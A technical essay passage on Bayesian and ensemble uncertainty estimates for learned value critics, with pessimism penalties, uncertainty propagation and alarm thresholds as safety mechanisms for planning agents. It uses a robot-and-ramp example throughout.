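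Suppose the robot's designers think the ramp is equally likely to lead to the ditch, for a true cost of 4, or to a landing, for a true cost of 0.5. No robot has taken the ramp, so the posterior stays at 50:50. The critic's prediction is 2.25, with a standard deviation of 1.75. If the ramp does lead to the ditch, the critic is wrong by one standard deviation, whereas the mean of the four ensemble critics was wrong by seven.

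If the world really is a random draw from the prior, the expected squared divergence at any state, given the data $\mathcal{D}$, equals the posterior variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar V(s) - J^\pi(s))^2 \mid \mathcal{D}\right] = \mathrm{Var}\left(J^\pi(s) \mid \mathcal{D}\right)$$

For a fixed policy, this holds at each state separately. It holds even at a state that a planner picks for its low predicted cost, because the planner chooses using only the data. It is not guaranteed for an ensemble that is calibrated only on average.

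The weak point is the prior. When the data can't distinguish two worlds, their posterior odds equal their prior odds, so on the ramp the critic's estimate just reflects the odds its designers chose. If they had given the ditch a 1% chance, the critic would have predicted 0.535 with a standard deviation of 0.35, and the error would have been ten times the standard deviation.

### Three ways to approximate the posterior

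A neural network has too many weights to compute its posterior exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method, approaches the exact answer if it runs for long enough, but *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) puts its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights. Larger critics need approximations that take less computation.

Dropout is one of the methods that need the least computation. It switches off a random subset of the network's units at each training step. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but if they leave it on, the same state gets a slightly different prediction each time, and the spread of those predictions serves as the uncertainty. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) argue in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this spread doesn't behave like a posterior. Training minimises the average loss over the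 dataset, and copying every example a thousand times doesn't change the average. The dropout spread therefore stays the same, whereas a real posterior would narrow. They admit that the case is somewhat contrived, and a variant of the method adjusts the dropout rate to the data, but standard dropout would give the same spread after one visit to the yard as after a thousand identical ones.

A Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained weights. The distribution is narrow in directions where a small change would quickly worsen the fit and wide where it would hardly matter. Applying this only to the last layer keeps the computation small. The earlier layers then act as a fixed function that turns a state into a list of features $\phi(s)$, and the prediction is a weighted sum of those features. If the training costs have noise variance $\sigma^2$ and each weight has prior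 variance $\lambda$, the critic's variance is

$$u(s) = \phi(s)^\top \left(\frac{\Phi^\top \Phi}{\sigma^2} + \frac{I}{\lambda}\right)^{-1} \phi(s)$$

where the rows of $\Phi$ are the features of the training states. If every state has its own feature and $\sigma^2 = \lambda = 1$, a state with $n$ visits gets a variance of $1/(n+1)$. That is 0.01 for a yard with 99 visits and 1 for the ramp.

*The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2017) uses almost the same formula as a substitute for counting visits. The formula ignores uncertainty about the features themselves. States that differ only in irrelevant details get similar features, which O'Donoghue and colleagues consider an advantage because an exploring agent then wastes less time. This could be a serious drawback for a safety alarm, because if the network has learned to treat the ramp like level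 ground, the ramp gets the same low variance as level ground.

Osband and colleagues keep the ensemble but add a randomised prior function to each critic. Each critic is then the sum of a trainable network and a fixed network with random weights. Training fits this sum to a slightly noisy copy of the data. Where there are data, the trainable network learns to cancel the random one, so the critics agree. Elsewhere, the random networks can keep the critics' estimates apart. This addresses a problem with ordinary critics, which may all learn to output zero everywhere, including at unseen states, if the agent has only ever observed zeros.

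For a linear critic, this procedure draws exact samples from the posterior. Let the prediction be $x^\top w$, let the prior on the weights be normal with mean $\bar w$ and covariance $\lambda I$, and let $y$ be the observed costs for inputs $X$, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Bayesian linear regression gives a normal posterior with

$$\text{covariance } A^{-1}, \quad \text{mean } A^{-1}\left(\frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\bar w}{\lambda}\right), \quad \text{where } A = \frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2} + \frac{I}{\lambda}$$

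To make one member of the ensemble, draw fixed weights $\tilde w$ from the prior and add fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the costs, which gives $\tilde y$. Let $w$ be the fixed weights plus the trained ones. Training minimises

$$\lVert \tilde y - Xw \rVert^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert w - \tilde w \rVert^2$$

in which the second term penalises large trained weights. Setting the gradient to zero gives

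$$w = A^{-1}\left(\frac{X^\top \tilde y}{\sigma^2} + \frac{\tilde w}{\lambda}\right)$$

Averaging over the random draws turns $\tilde y$ into $y$ and $\tilde w$ into $\bar w$, which gives the posterior mean. The two sources of randomness are independent, so the covariance of $w$ is

$$A^{-1}\left(\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2} + \frac{I}{\lambda}\right)A^{-1} = A^{-1}AA^{-1} = A^{-1}$$

which is the posterior covariance. Since $w$ is a linear function of normal variables, it is also normal, so each member is an exact posterior sample. The noise on the costs matters. Without it, the term $X^\top X/\sigma^2$ would drop out of the middle bracket and the members would agree too closely.

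The prior variance $\lambda$, unlike the size of an ordinary ensemble's starting weights, is a claim about how much true costs vary, so people can dispute or test it.

### Which random prior?

The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, where the choice of random function matters a great deal. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compared three ten-member ensembles on a synthetic curve with clusters of training points. Uncertainty collapsed between the clusters in both the ordinary ensemble and the one with standard random networks as priors. Those networks were almost straight lines over the range of the data, so cancelling them at the clusters also cancelled them in between. The third ensemble's priors were random sums of cosine waves, whose wiggliness the researchers could set directly. Its uncertainty grew with distance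 from the data, as it should.

They also found a problem specific to critics. With bootstrapped targets, each critic's fixed random prior function $g$ appears in both the prediction and the target. The trainable part then behaves as though every observed reward included a noise term, $\gamma g(s') - g(s)$. Diaz-Bone and colleagues avoid this by training separate networks to predict the mean value, cancel the prior and estimate the uncertainty passed back from later states. On a simulated task of swinging up a pole on a cart, this made the uncertainty better at identifying unfamiliar states and more closely correlated with the actual value error. The mean prediction also came closer to the measured returns.

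This evidence is favourable, and it is relevant to a safety alarm because it compares uncertainty with error. But it comes from one task with a simple state description, and the researchers warn that their smoothness assumption may not suit learned representations, which a critic in LeCun's design would receive. Their final algorithm also passes back the absolute value of the leftover randomness instead of its signed value, because this produced better exploration. The result is therefore a useful measure of novelty, but no longer a sample from a posterior over values.

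### How uncertainty travels through time

A critic's uncertainty at one state depends on its uncertainty about the states that follow. Ordinary training can lose this connection. Suppose a state always leads to a second state at no cost, and a critic correctly represents the second state's value as a normal variable $Y$ with mean $\mu_Y$ and variance $\sigma_Y^2$. If we fit an independent normal variable $X$ to it by squared error, the loss (ignoring the discount) is

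$$\mathbb{E}[(X-Y)^2] = (\mu - \mu_Y)^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma_Y^2$$

The loss is smallest at $\sigma = 0$, so the critic would be completely certain about the first state's value, even though it is the same unknown number as the second's. Osband and colleagues, who give this example, point out that many Bayesian methods for reinforcement learning used this loss. Their own ensemble avoids the problem because each critic learns from its own target, so a critic that gives the second state a high value also gives the first a high value.

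The uncertainty Bellman equation is another solution. It calculates the variance at each state from the variances at the next states, much as an ordinary critic calculates costs. O'Donoghue and colleagues derive it by imagining one possible world drawn from the posterior, with average costs $\hat c$ and transition probabilities $\hat P$. For a fixed policy, the true cost in that world obeys

$$\hat V(s) = \hat c(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\, \hat V(s')$$

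Suppose that no run visits the same state twice and that the posterior treats the unknowns at different states as independent. Including the time step in the state guarantees the first condition. Then $\hat c(s)$ and $\hat P(\cdot \mid s)$ are independent of $\hat V(s')$. If $\hat c$ and $\hat P$ are also independent of each other, the variance of $\hat V(s)$ is the variance of $\hat c(s)$ plus $\gamma^2$ times the variance of $\sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s)\,\hat V(s')$.

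Let $\bar P$ be the posterior mean of $\hat P$. Because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, the variance of the sum is at most

$$\sum_{s'} \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\hat P(s' \mid s)\hat V(s')\right)}{\bar P(s' \mid s)}$$

By independence, the numerator equals $\mathrm{Var}(\hat P)\,\mathbb{E}[\hat V^2] + \bar P^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\hat V)$. If no cost exceeds $V_{\max}$ in size, then

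$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V(s)) \le \nu(s) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s)\, \mathrm{Var}(\hat V(s'))$$

$$\nu(s) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat c(s)) + \gamma^2 V_{\max}^2 \sum_{s'} \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat P(s' \mid s))}{\bar P(s' \mid s)}$$

The term $\nu(s)$ is the local uncertainty. Replacing the inequality with an equality and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat V)$ with a new function $u$ gives the uncertainty Bellman equation. Both $u$ and the posterior variance are zero at the end of a run, and working backwards from there shows that $u$ is an upper bound on the variance at every earlier step, as long as the assumptions hold.

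The posterior variance on the ramp was 1.75², or 3.06. If the robot's policy is to take the ramp, the true cost of the yard is 1 + ½ × 4 = 3 in one world and 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.25 in the other. The variance in the yard is therefore 0.77, which is the variance on the ramp multiplied by $\gamma^2$ = ¼.

Variances add up along a path in this way, but standard deviations don't. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action that leads to one uncertain reward with an action that leads through ten rewards, each with a tenth of the variance. The two totals are equally uncertain, but adding up the ten standard deviations, as many exploration methods do, makes the second look about 3.2 (√10) times as uncertain.

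The equation relies on the errors being independent. If the same mistake affects all ten steps, the standard deviations add up, and the equation's answer is too low by a factor of 3.2. A neural critic that is wrong about one ramp will probably be wrong about the next, so the upper bound may not hold in practice.

O'Donoghue and colleagues tested the idea on 57 Atari games, though they acknowledge that several of their assumptions fail there. They computed the local uncertainty with the last-layer formula and trained a second output of the network to predict $u$. The agent explored by adding random noise to each action's value in proportion to its uncertainty. The median score relative to human performance rose from 79% for the standard agent to 126% for the best version. An agent that used the local uncertainty as an exploration bonus, without propagating it back through time, scored 77%.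 Propagation helped exploration, but game scores don't measure how closely the uncertainty matched the critic's errors.

### An exact equation, and QU-SAC

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, replace the upper bound with an exact result. In their main theorem the reward function is known and only the transitions are uncertain, which suits an agent with a hardwired cost. The variance at a state is then

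$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V(s)) = \gamma^2 \left( \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\left[(\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat P}\hat V(s'))^2\right] - \left(\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat P}\hat V(s')\right)^2 \right)$$

Rewriting both squares with the identity $(\mathbb{E}Y)^2 = \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mathrm{Var}(Y)$, and using the same independence assumptions, they get

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V(s)) = \gamma^2 \ell(s) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s)\, \mathrm{Var}(\hat V(s'))$$

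$$\ell(s) = \mathrm{Var}_{s' \sim \bar P}\left(\bar V(s')\right) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{s' \sim \hat P}\left(\hat V(s')\right)\right]$$

The first part of $\ell$ is the total spread of the next state's mean value. The second is the average spread due to chance alone, so subtracting it leaves only epistemic uncertainty. An earlier bound from other researchers subtracts too little, except in special cases such as when neither the world nor the policy is random. In a small example with two unknown probabilities, the exact variance at the start was 15.7 and the earlier bound was 21.3, about 36% too high. An agent relying on the earlier bound would be needlessly cautious about states that are merely random.

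For continuous control, Luis and colleagues built an algorithm called QU-SAC. It trains several models of the world on the same data, and each model generates short simulated runs that train a critic of its own. Another network then learns the propagated variance $U$, and the policy maximises

$$\bar Q(s,a) + \lambda \sqrt{U(s,a)}$$

where $\bar Q$ is the mean of the critics' predicted rewards and $\lambda$ is now a setting for the attitude to risk. A positive $\lambda$ makes the agent curious and a negative one makes it cautious.

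QU-SAC uses the variance among the critics in place of the theoretically motivated local uncertainty, which was typically around 0.001, too small for the network to learn from easily. Propagating this variance can't reveal an error that all the critics share. Propagation also counts some uncertainty more than once, because each critic's prediction already covers the whole future. If the disagreement were the same at every state and the discount factor were 0.99, the propagated variance would be about 49 times the disagreement. The ranking of states by uncertainty may still be useful, and a smaller $\lambda$ can compensate for the scale.

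In small grid worlds, where the exact equation applies more directly, it led to faster exploration than the older bound. QU-SAC did best in four of six simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards. The cautious version learned from 12 fixed datasets of simulated robot movement and averaged 70.2 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. A comparable method that penalises uncertainty in the world model averaged 66.8, and the best competitor averaged 79.3.

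A more informative comparison tested versions of the three critics whose only safeguard was the uncertainty penalty. On datasets for a one-legged hopping robot, propagated disagreement worked much better than unpropagated disagreement. Most of the alternatives needed a second safeguard, taking the lower of two critics' predictions, to do well. So propagation improves an ensemble, at least when the data are fixed and the agent can't correct its mistakes by acting on them.

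### Overconfidence without data

A posterior only gives probability to functions that the model includes. Suppose a critic assigns the same unknown cost to every slope and starts with a very wide prior over that cost. The robot has logged 400 gentle slopes with a true cost of 1, each measured with a noise standard deviation of 1. The posterior standard deviation is then about 1/√400 = 0.05 for every slope, including a steep one whose true cost is 4. The critic's estimate for the steep slope is off by about sixty posterior standard deviations, and logging more gentle slopes would shrink the standard deviation without correcting the error.

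*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of error invisible, because the posterior narrows around the best function the model can represent, whether or not that function is right. But in its measurements, the invisible error shrank faster than the ensemble's spread as language models grew, so the spread captured a growing share of the total error.

Approximations add errors of their own, even when the model and prior are good. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that dropout in a network with one hidden layer can't be more uncertain between two clusters of data than it is at both of them. Such a network outputs $\sum_i w_i\, \psi(a_i(x)) + b$, where each $a_i$ is a linear function of the input plus a constant and $\psi$ sets negative numbers to zero. Dropout randomises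 the output weights $w_i$ independently, so the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(f(x)) = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}(w_i)\, \psi(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(b)$$

Each $\psi(a_i(x))^2$ is convex, and so is their sum. On the straight line between two points, a convex function never rises above the higher of its values at those points. If the ramp's description lies between those of the yard and the ditch, where the robot has plenty of data, dropout must give the ramp a low uncertainty, whatever the prior or training method.

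Foong and colleagues prove a similar but weaker limit for mean-field variational inference, a popular approximation that treats all the weights as independent. HMC didn't have the problem on the same data, so the problem came from the approximation rather than the Bayesian model. With two hidden layers, both approximations can in principle represent any pattern of uncertainty, but training often failed to find the right one.

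It is less clear how much depth helps in practice. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives an example of a three-layer mean-field network that was noticeably uncertain between clusters, though less so than HMC. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that a Laplace approximation over the network's weights handled gaps between clusters far better than the mean-field method. The choice of approximation therefore matters at least as much as the choice to use a Bayesian method.

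### Inputs optimised against the network

Research on adversarial examples is relevant here because a planner searches for states with low predictions. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Several papers had claimed that Bayesian networks resist such attacks or can detect them through their uncertainty. Feng and colleagues re-examined four of these papers and found mistakes in the code, such as applying the same normalising function twice. One paper had reported that an HMC-trained network kept 97% accuracy on attacked images of handwritten digits, but its accuracy was about 2% after corrections.

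They then ran their own tests on digits with four kinds of Bayesian network. Half of the test images were clean and half were attacked. They discarded the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all discard rates up to 99%. If every attacked image fools the classifier, perfect detection scores 87.5%, discarding at random scores 50%, and discarding all the clean images first scores 12.5%.

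| Approximation | One-step attack on accuracy | 40-step attack on accuracy | 80-step attack on accuracy, then uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 |
| Dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 |
| Mean-field | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 |
| Function-space variational inference | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 |

The one-step results somewhat overstate how well the detectors work, because the networks still classified some of those images correctly. The 40-step attack is more worrying because it left three of the four networks more confident about the attacked images than about the clean ones, even though it took no account of uncertainty. HMC did much better and stayed above chance on digits. On pictures of clothing, it fell to 47.7% and 41.3% under the two stronger attacks, still well ahead of the others. Better inference helped, but not enough to make the uncertainty a dependable filter.

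The comparison with planning is imperfect. These attacks move away from the known correct answer, whereas a planner moves towards low predicted cost, where the true cost is often low too. The attacks can also change any pixel, while a planner can only reach states through its actions. But a planner doesn't have to stay close to a familiar input, and one that follows the critic's gradient for many steps is more like the 40-step attack than the one-step attack.

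Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, extend the attacks to models that predict numbers, as critics do. Their method can push a model's whole predictive distribution, including its stated uncertainty, towards one the attacker chooses, and it needs only samples from the model. It works even on linear regression with an exact posterior, but that doesn't show that a planner would cause a divergence. The attacker falsifies the input while the real situation stays the same, whereas the true cost changes when a planner chooses a different state.

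*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025), by contrast, reports that dropout uncertainty rose sharply when three standard attacks targeted a face classifier, and recommends it for flagging suspicious inputs. Feng and colleagues had found no such benefit on photos of cats and dogs once they fixed the earlier code. Whether dropout uncertainty reveals an attack may therefore depend on the dataset and the details of the attack, which would make it a poor basis for a safety mechanism. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) instead trains Bayesian networks on attacked inputs. The equivalent for a critic would be training on the states its own planner finds.

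### What would exact sampling add?

Many of these failures come from approximations, so a defender of Bayesian critics can reply that nobody has fairly tested an exact one. Young's collapse theorem describes ensembles that converge on the same hedged average, and Young agrees that samples from the true posterior would show the uncertainty those ensembles lose. In the earlier example of robots at many sites, if ditches and landings are equally common, well-trained critics all output 2.25 for a ramp. Samples from the true posterior would be split between 4 and 0.5, with the correct standard deviation of 1.75.

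This works only if the samples cover the right unknown, which here is the kind of ramp at the current site. An ordinary critic has weights but no variable for the kind of ramp, and data from thousands of sites would narrow the posterior to weights that output 2.25. Even perfect HMC over those weights would then find almost no uncertainty. The designers would have to make the type of site a variable that the model infers, which means they must already suspect that sites differ.

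Richer posteriors can help when the model suits the problem. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that the networks in ensembles for graph-structured data barely disagreed, even where their errors grew. On one dataset, a Gaussian process, which represents a posterior over functions directly, had much more epistemic uncertainty than the ensembles and made better probabilistic predictions.

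Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, expects posterior sampling to have an advantage over ordinary ensembles when data are scarce, and to capture extra uncertainty when a network has more weights than it needs. Some of that extra uncertainty does not help a critic, because it concerns different weight settings that produce exactly the same predictions.

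## How does an uncertainty penalty or alarm work, and what must be true for it to protect the agent?

An uncertainty estimate can protect an agent only if it changes what the agent does. Designers can add the uncertainty to each plan's predicted cost, judge each plan by the most pessimistic critic in an ensemble, or make the agent stop or hand over control when the uncertainty gets too high.

### Penalty, worst member and threshold

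For each plan $p$, let $V(p)$ be the total predicted cost and $u(p)$ the estimated uncertainty. An agent with an uncertainty penalty picks the plan with the lowest value of

$$V(p) + \kappa\, u(p)$$

where the multiplier $\kappa$ sets how cautious the agent is. Researchers who work with rewards subtract the penalty instead, and call the general approach pessimism. Agents built to explore use the opposite sign, so that uncertain options look better.

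The worst-member rule scores each plan by the highest cost that any critic predicts. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is roughly the same as penalizing the critics' standard deviation, with a multiplier set by the number of critics. If the critics' predictions behave like draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 2 is on average about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 10 about 1.5, and the highest of 500 about 3. According to *UNIQ* (2026), the multiplier grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ for $N$ critics, so extra caution soon requires many more critics.

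An and colleagues needed 500 critics on one simulated hopping task. They found that a small step away from a recorded action could change all the critics' predictions in the same way, so the spread of their predictions stayed small just outside the data. Training the critics to respond differently to such steps cut the number needed to about a tenth. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies a worst-member rule to language models trained on human preferences. In its analysis, the best ensemble is the smallest one that still guarantees pessimism.

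The four critics from earlier predicted 0, 0, 1 and 1 for the ramp. Under the worst-member rule, the ramp counts as 1, so taking it has a predicted cost of 1 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. This is less than the cost of waiting, which is 2, so the robot still ends up in the ditch. With a penalty, the ramp counts as 0.5 + 0.5$\kappa$, and the robot stays in the yard only if $\kappa$ is above 3.

A threshold on uncertainty can serve as an alarm. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) marks a state and action as unknown when an ensemble of world models makes predictions that differ too much about what happens next. The planner then treats the unknown pair as leading to a permanent halt with the worst possible reward. Alternatively, the agent can ask for help. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) describes an idealised agent that plans for the worst case over a set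 of world models and may defer to a mentor at any step. Under Cohen's assumptions, the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero.

The alarm has to go off while the agent can still avoid the failure. A warning on the ramp is useless because the ramp always leads to the ditch. To catch danger early enough, the controller in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) simulates each proposed sequence of actions before it acts. If the predicted chance of spilling a bottle gets too high anywhere in the simulation, a fallback controller takes over.

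### The basic guarantee

Let $J(p)$ be the true cost of plan $p$, and suppose that some bound $b(p)$, such as $\kappa u(p)$, satisfies

$$|V(p) - J(p)| \le b(p) \quad \text{for every plan } p$$

Let $\hat p$ be the plan with the lowest $V + b$, which the agent chooses, and let $p^*$ be the plan with the lowest true cost. Then

$$J(\hat p) \;\le\; V(\hat p) + b(\hat p) \;\le\; V(p^*) + b(p^*) \;\le\; J(p^*) + 2b(p^*)$$

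The first inequality is the error bound at the chosen plan. The second holds because the agent chose the plan with the lowest score, and the last is the error bound at the best plan. So the true cost of the agent's plan is at most $2b(p^*)$ higher than that of the best plan.

An agent that minimises $V$ alone has a weaker guarantee under the same condition. Its extra cost is at most $b(p^*) + b(\hat p)$, and $b(\hat p)$ could be very large because nothing stops the agent from choosing a very uncertain plan. With the penalty, the guarantee depends only on the best plan's uncertainty. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that the argument also works with any other plan in place of $p^*$, so even if the best plan is very uncertain, the penalised agent is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as any plan that the data cover well.

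The proof needs the error bound to hold for every plan because nobody knows in advance which plan will get the lowest score. If the bound fails for even one plan, the agent may choose that plan.

Suppose an agent with a multiplier of 2 compares three plans:

| Plan | Predicted cost | Spread | Bound (2 × spread) | Predicted cost + bound | True cost | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
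| B | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 9 | 6 |

Without the penalty, the agent picks B. The penalty raises B's score above A's, so the agent rejects B, but it then picks C, which is just as bad. Valid bounds would have limited the cost of the agent's choice to 5 + 2 × 1 = 7, but C's error is fifteen times its bound. B's error also exceeds its bound, but this does no harm because the penalty only had to raise B's score above A's. Valid bounds are sufficient for protection but not always necessary.

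No multiplier $\kappa$ would make the agent choose A, because C has both a lower predicted cost and a lower spread. Raising $\kappa$ to 30 makes all three bounds valid, but C still wins, 9 to 20. The guarantee then holds but is useless, because it only limits the cost to 5 + 2 × 15 = 35. A threshold doesn't help either, because any threshold low enough to reject C also rejects A and B.

C is an example of shared error, which *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) acknowledges as a limit of the penalty in its recommendation system. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a penalty with a threshold, above which it replaces the penalty with the largest possible error. That is always a valid bound, so B would be safe to include, but C would fall below the threshold.

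### The guarantee over many steps

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a version for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try anything new. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step $h$, it estimates the value of every state and action from the data, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, and uses the reduced value when it estimates the step before. The penalty must bound the error of each estimate for all states, actions and steps at once, with probability at least $1 - \xi$. When it does, the learned policy falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

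$$2 \sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

This is the same three-line proof, but the total penalty along the best policy's path replaces the best plan's bound.

Finding a penalty that meets the condition is difficult. Jin and colleagues found one for problems in which rewards and transitions are exactly linear in a known list of $d$ features. Their penalty is a multiplier $\beta$ times the square root of a variance much like the last-layer formula given earlier. They set $\beta = c\,dH\sqrt{\ln(2dHK/\xi)}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, $K$ is the number of recorded runs and $c$ is an unspecified constant. With 10 features, 100 steps, 1,000 runs and $\xi$ = 0.05, $\beta$ is about 4,200$c$. If $c$ were 1, even a step with the same features in every recorded run could get a penalty of 132, although a whole run can't earn more than 100. The form of the penalty is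 therefore easier to justify than any practical value of $\beta$.

Valid bounds are harder to get when a plan has many steps, because the error depends on how well the data cover the states that the plan would visit. Predicting those states requires knowledge of the world that the agent lacks. Jiang and Xie describe how to get around this by keeping every value function that fits the data well enough and judging each policy by the most pessimistic one. This is the worst-member rule applied to all plausible critics instead of the few that training happened to produce. If both a ditch and a landing are plausible, the most pessimistic value for the ramp is at least 4, so taking it has a predicted cost of at least 3 and the robot waits. The guarantee still requires the correct value function to be among the candidates.

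The guarantee is weaker for a critic that predicts the results of past behaviour. Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, use such a critic to start up a simulated chemical reactor. They prove that choosing actions with an uncertainty penalty can't do much worse than the recorded operating practice if the bounds hold at every state the controller visits and uncertainty about the past actions is low there. They call this a heuristic justification because the condition is hardest to meet at the action the controller picks.

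### How large should the multiplier be?

A bound that holds for one plan may fail when the agent compares many. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies choices among $k$ options whose average rewards the agent estimates from independent, noisy samples. For all the bounds to hold at once with probability $1-\delta$, it uses a multiplier of $\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$. At $\delta$ = 0.05, this gives 2.4 for one option, 3.9 for a hundred and 5.8 for a million. The increase is modest, but the formula only covers random noise of a known size, so it wouldn't correct an error that remains however many samples the agent has.

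Chan and colleagues use a multiplier of 3. If the critic's posterior is correct, the true value of any one action is above its penalised estimate with a probability of 99.87%. But the controller compares several hundred actions at every step. With 300 actions and independent errors, the chance that at least one bound fails would be about a third. The actual chance is probably lower because similar actions have correlated errors, but the 99.87% still doesn't apply to the action the controller selects.

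Their experiments also show how hard it is to choose $\kappa$ from calibration data. They trained two Gaussian-process versions of the critic on recorded start-ups of the reactor. The versions made different assumptions about how smoothly the reward varies, and their training also differed somewhat. On held-out start-ups, they were almost equally accurate, and both versions' 95% intervals contained 94% of the outcomes.

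Without a penalty, the first version failed in 13 of 15 runs and the second in all 15. In most of the 13 failures, the controller raised the coolant to 400 K, although it had stayed between 340 and 344 K in the recorded runs. The critic had no data at 400 K and predicted the average return in its training data, and the reactor overheated. A penalty multiplier $\kappa$ of 0.5 prevented every failure in the first version. The second version still failed in 12 of 15 runs at 0.25, and it didn't settle reliably within the range of the recorded data until $\kappa$ reached 3. The researchers chose 3 using the same noise sequences on which they report their results, so it might not work as well elsewhere.

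The multiplier affects how plans rank only if the uncertainty differs between them, because adding the same amount to every plan's cost leaves their order unchanged. Xiao and colleagues note that when every option has the same number of samples, pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules all make the same choice. The method described earlier that gave every state an uncertainty of 0.1 was perfectly calibrated on its test set, but as a penalty it would not change the choice between plans of equal length. A uniform bound can still affect whether the agent acts at all. If stopping has a known cost of 6, adding 5 to the cost of each of the three plans raises the lowest predicted cost from 2 to 7, so the agent stops.

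### The price of excess caution

With a penalty, the agent treats an unknown option as bad even if it is good. In the alternative world where the ramp leads to a landing, taking it costs 1 + ½ × 0.5 = 1.25, while waiting still costs 2. A penalty that keeps the robot in the yard therefore lowers its cost by 1 if there is a ditch and raises it by 0.75 if there is a landing. The robot's data are identical in both worlds, so no setting of $\kappa$ based on those data can be right in both.

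*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tests this trade-off with an agent that chooses between two options 100 times in a row. Its training data cover only one option, which gives a reward half of the time, and an ensemble's predictions differ about ten times as much for the other. With a large enough penalty, the agent always takes the familiar option. An agent trained without a penalty, on all the ensemble's possible worlds, briefly tries the unfamiliar option and then settles on the better one. It collected slightly less reward than the cautious agent when the unfamiliar option was worse, and clearly more when it was better. But the experiment favors agents that try things, because a bad choice wastes only one turn, while a robot that tries the ramp and lands in the ditch can't try again.

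Xiao and colleagues prove that pessimistic, neutral and optimistic rules have nearly the same worst-case loss, so the worst case gives little reason to prefer caution. A pessimistic rule does well if the data cover at least one good option. If the data cover only the bad options, it picks one of those, while an optimistic rule picks something better. Xiao and colleagues do give one reason to prefer pessimism. If chance decides which of the $k$ options have plentiful data, their bound on the loss is lower for the pessimistic rule than for the optimistic one with probability at least $1 - 1/k$. For a safety mechanism, the stronger reason is probably that some mistakes are irreversible.

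Too much caution can make an agent perform poorly. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested guardrails that reject an action when its estimated probability of harm is above a threshold. One overestimated harm so much that it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a penalty weight of 5 did noticeably worse than 0.5 or 1 on two simulated running tasks, but made little difference on a third.

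### False alarms and missed alarms

A common way to set an alarm's threshold is conformal prediction, which uses the ranking of past scores. Suppose engineers record the highest uncertainty reached in each of 99 successful runs and set the threshold at the 95th lowest of these values. If a new successful run is of the same kind as the others, its highest uncertainty is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold.

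This limits false alarms but not the number of failures the alarm misses. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) accepts this limitation because people can't work with a monitor that keeps raising false alarms. It explains that guaranteeing detection would require either examples of failures or assumptions about what future failures will look like.

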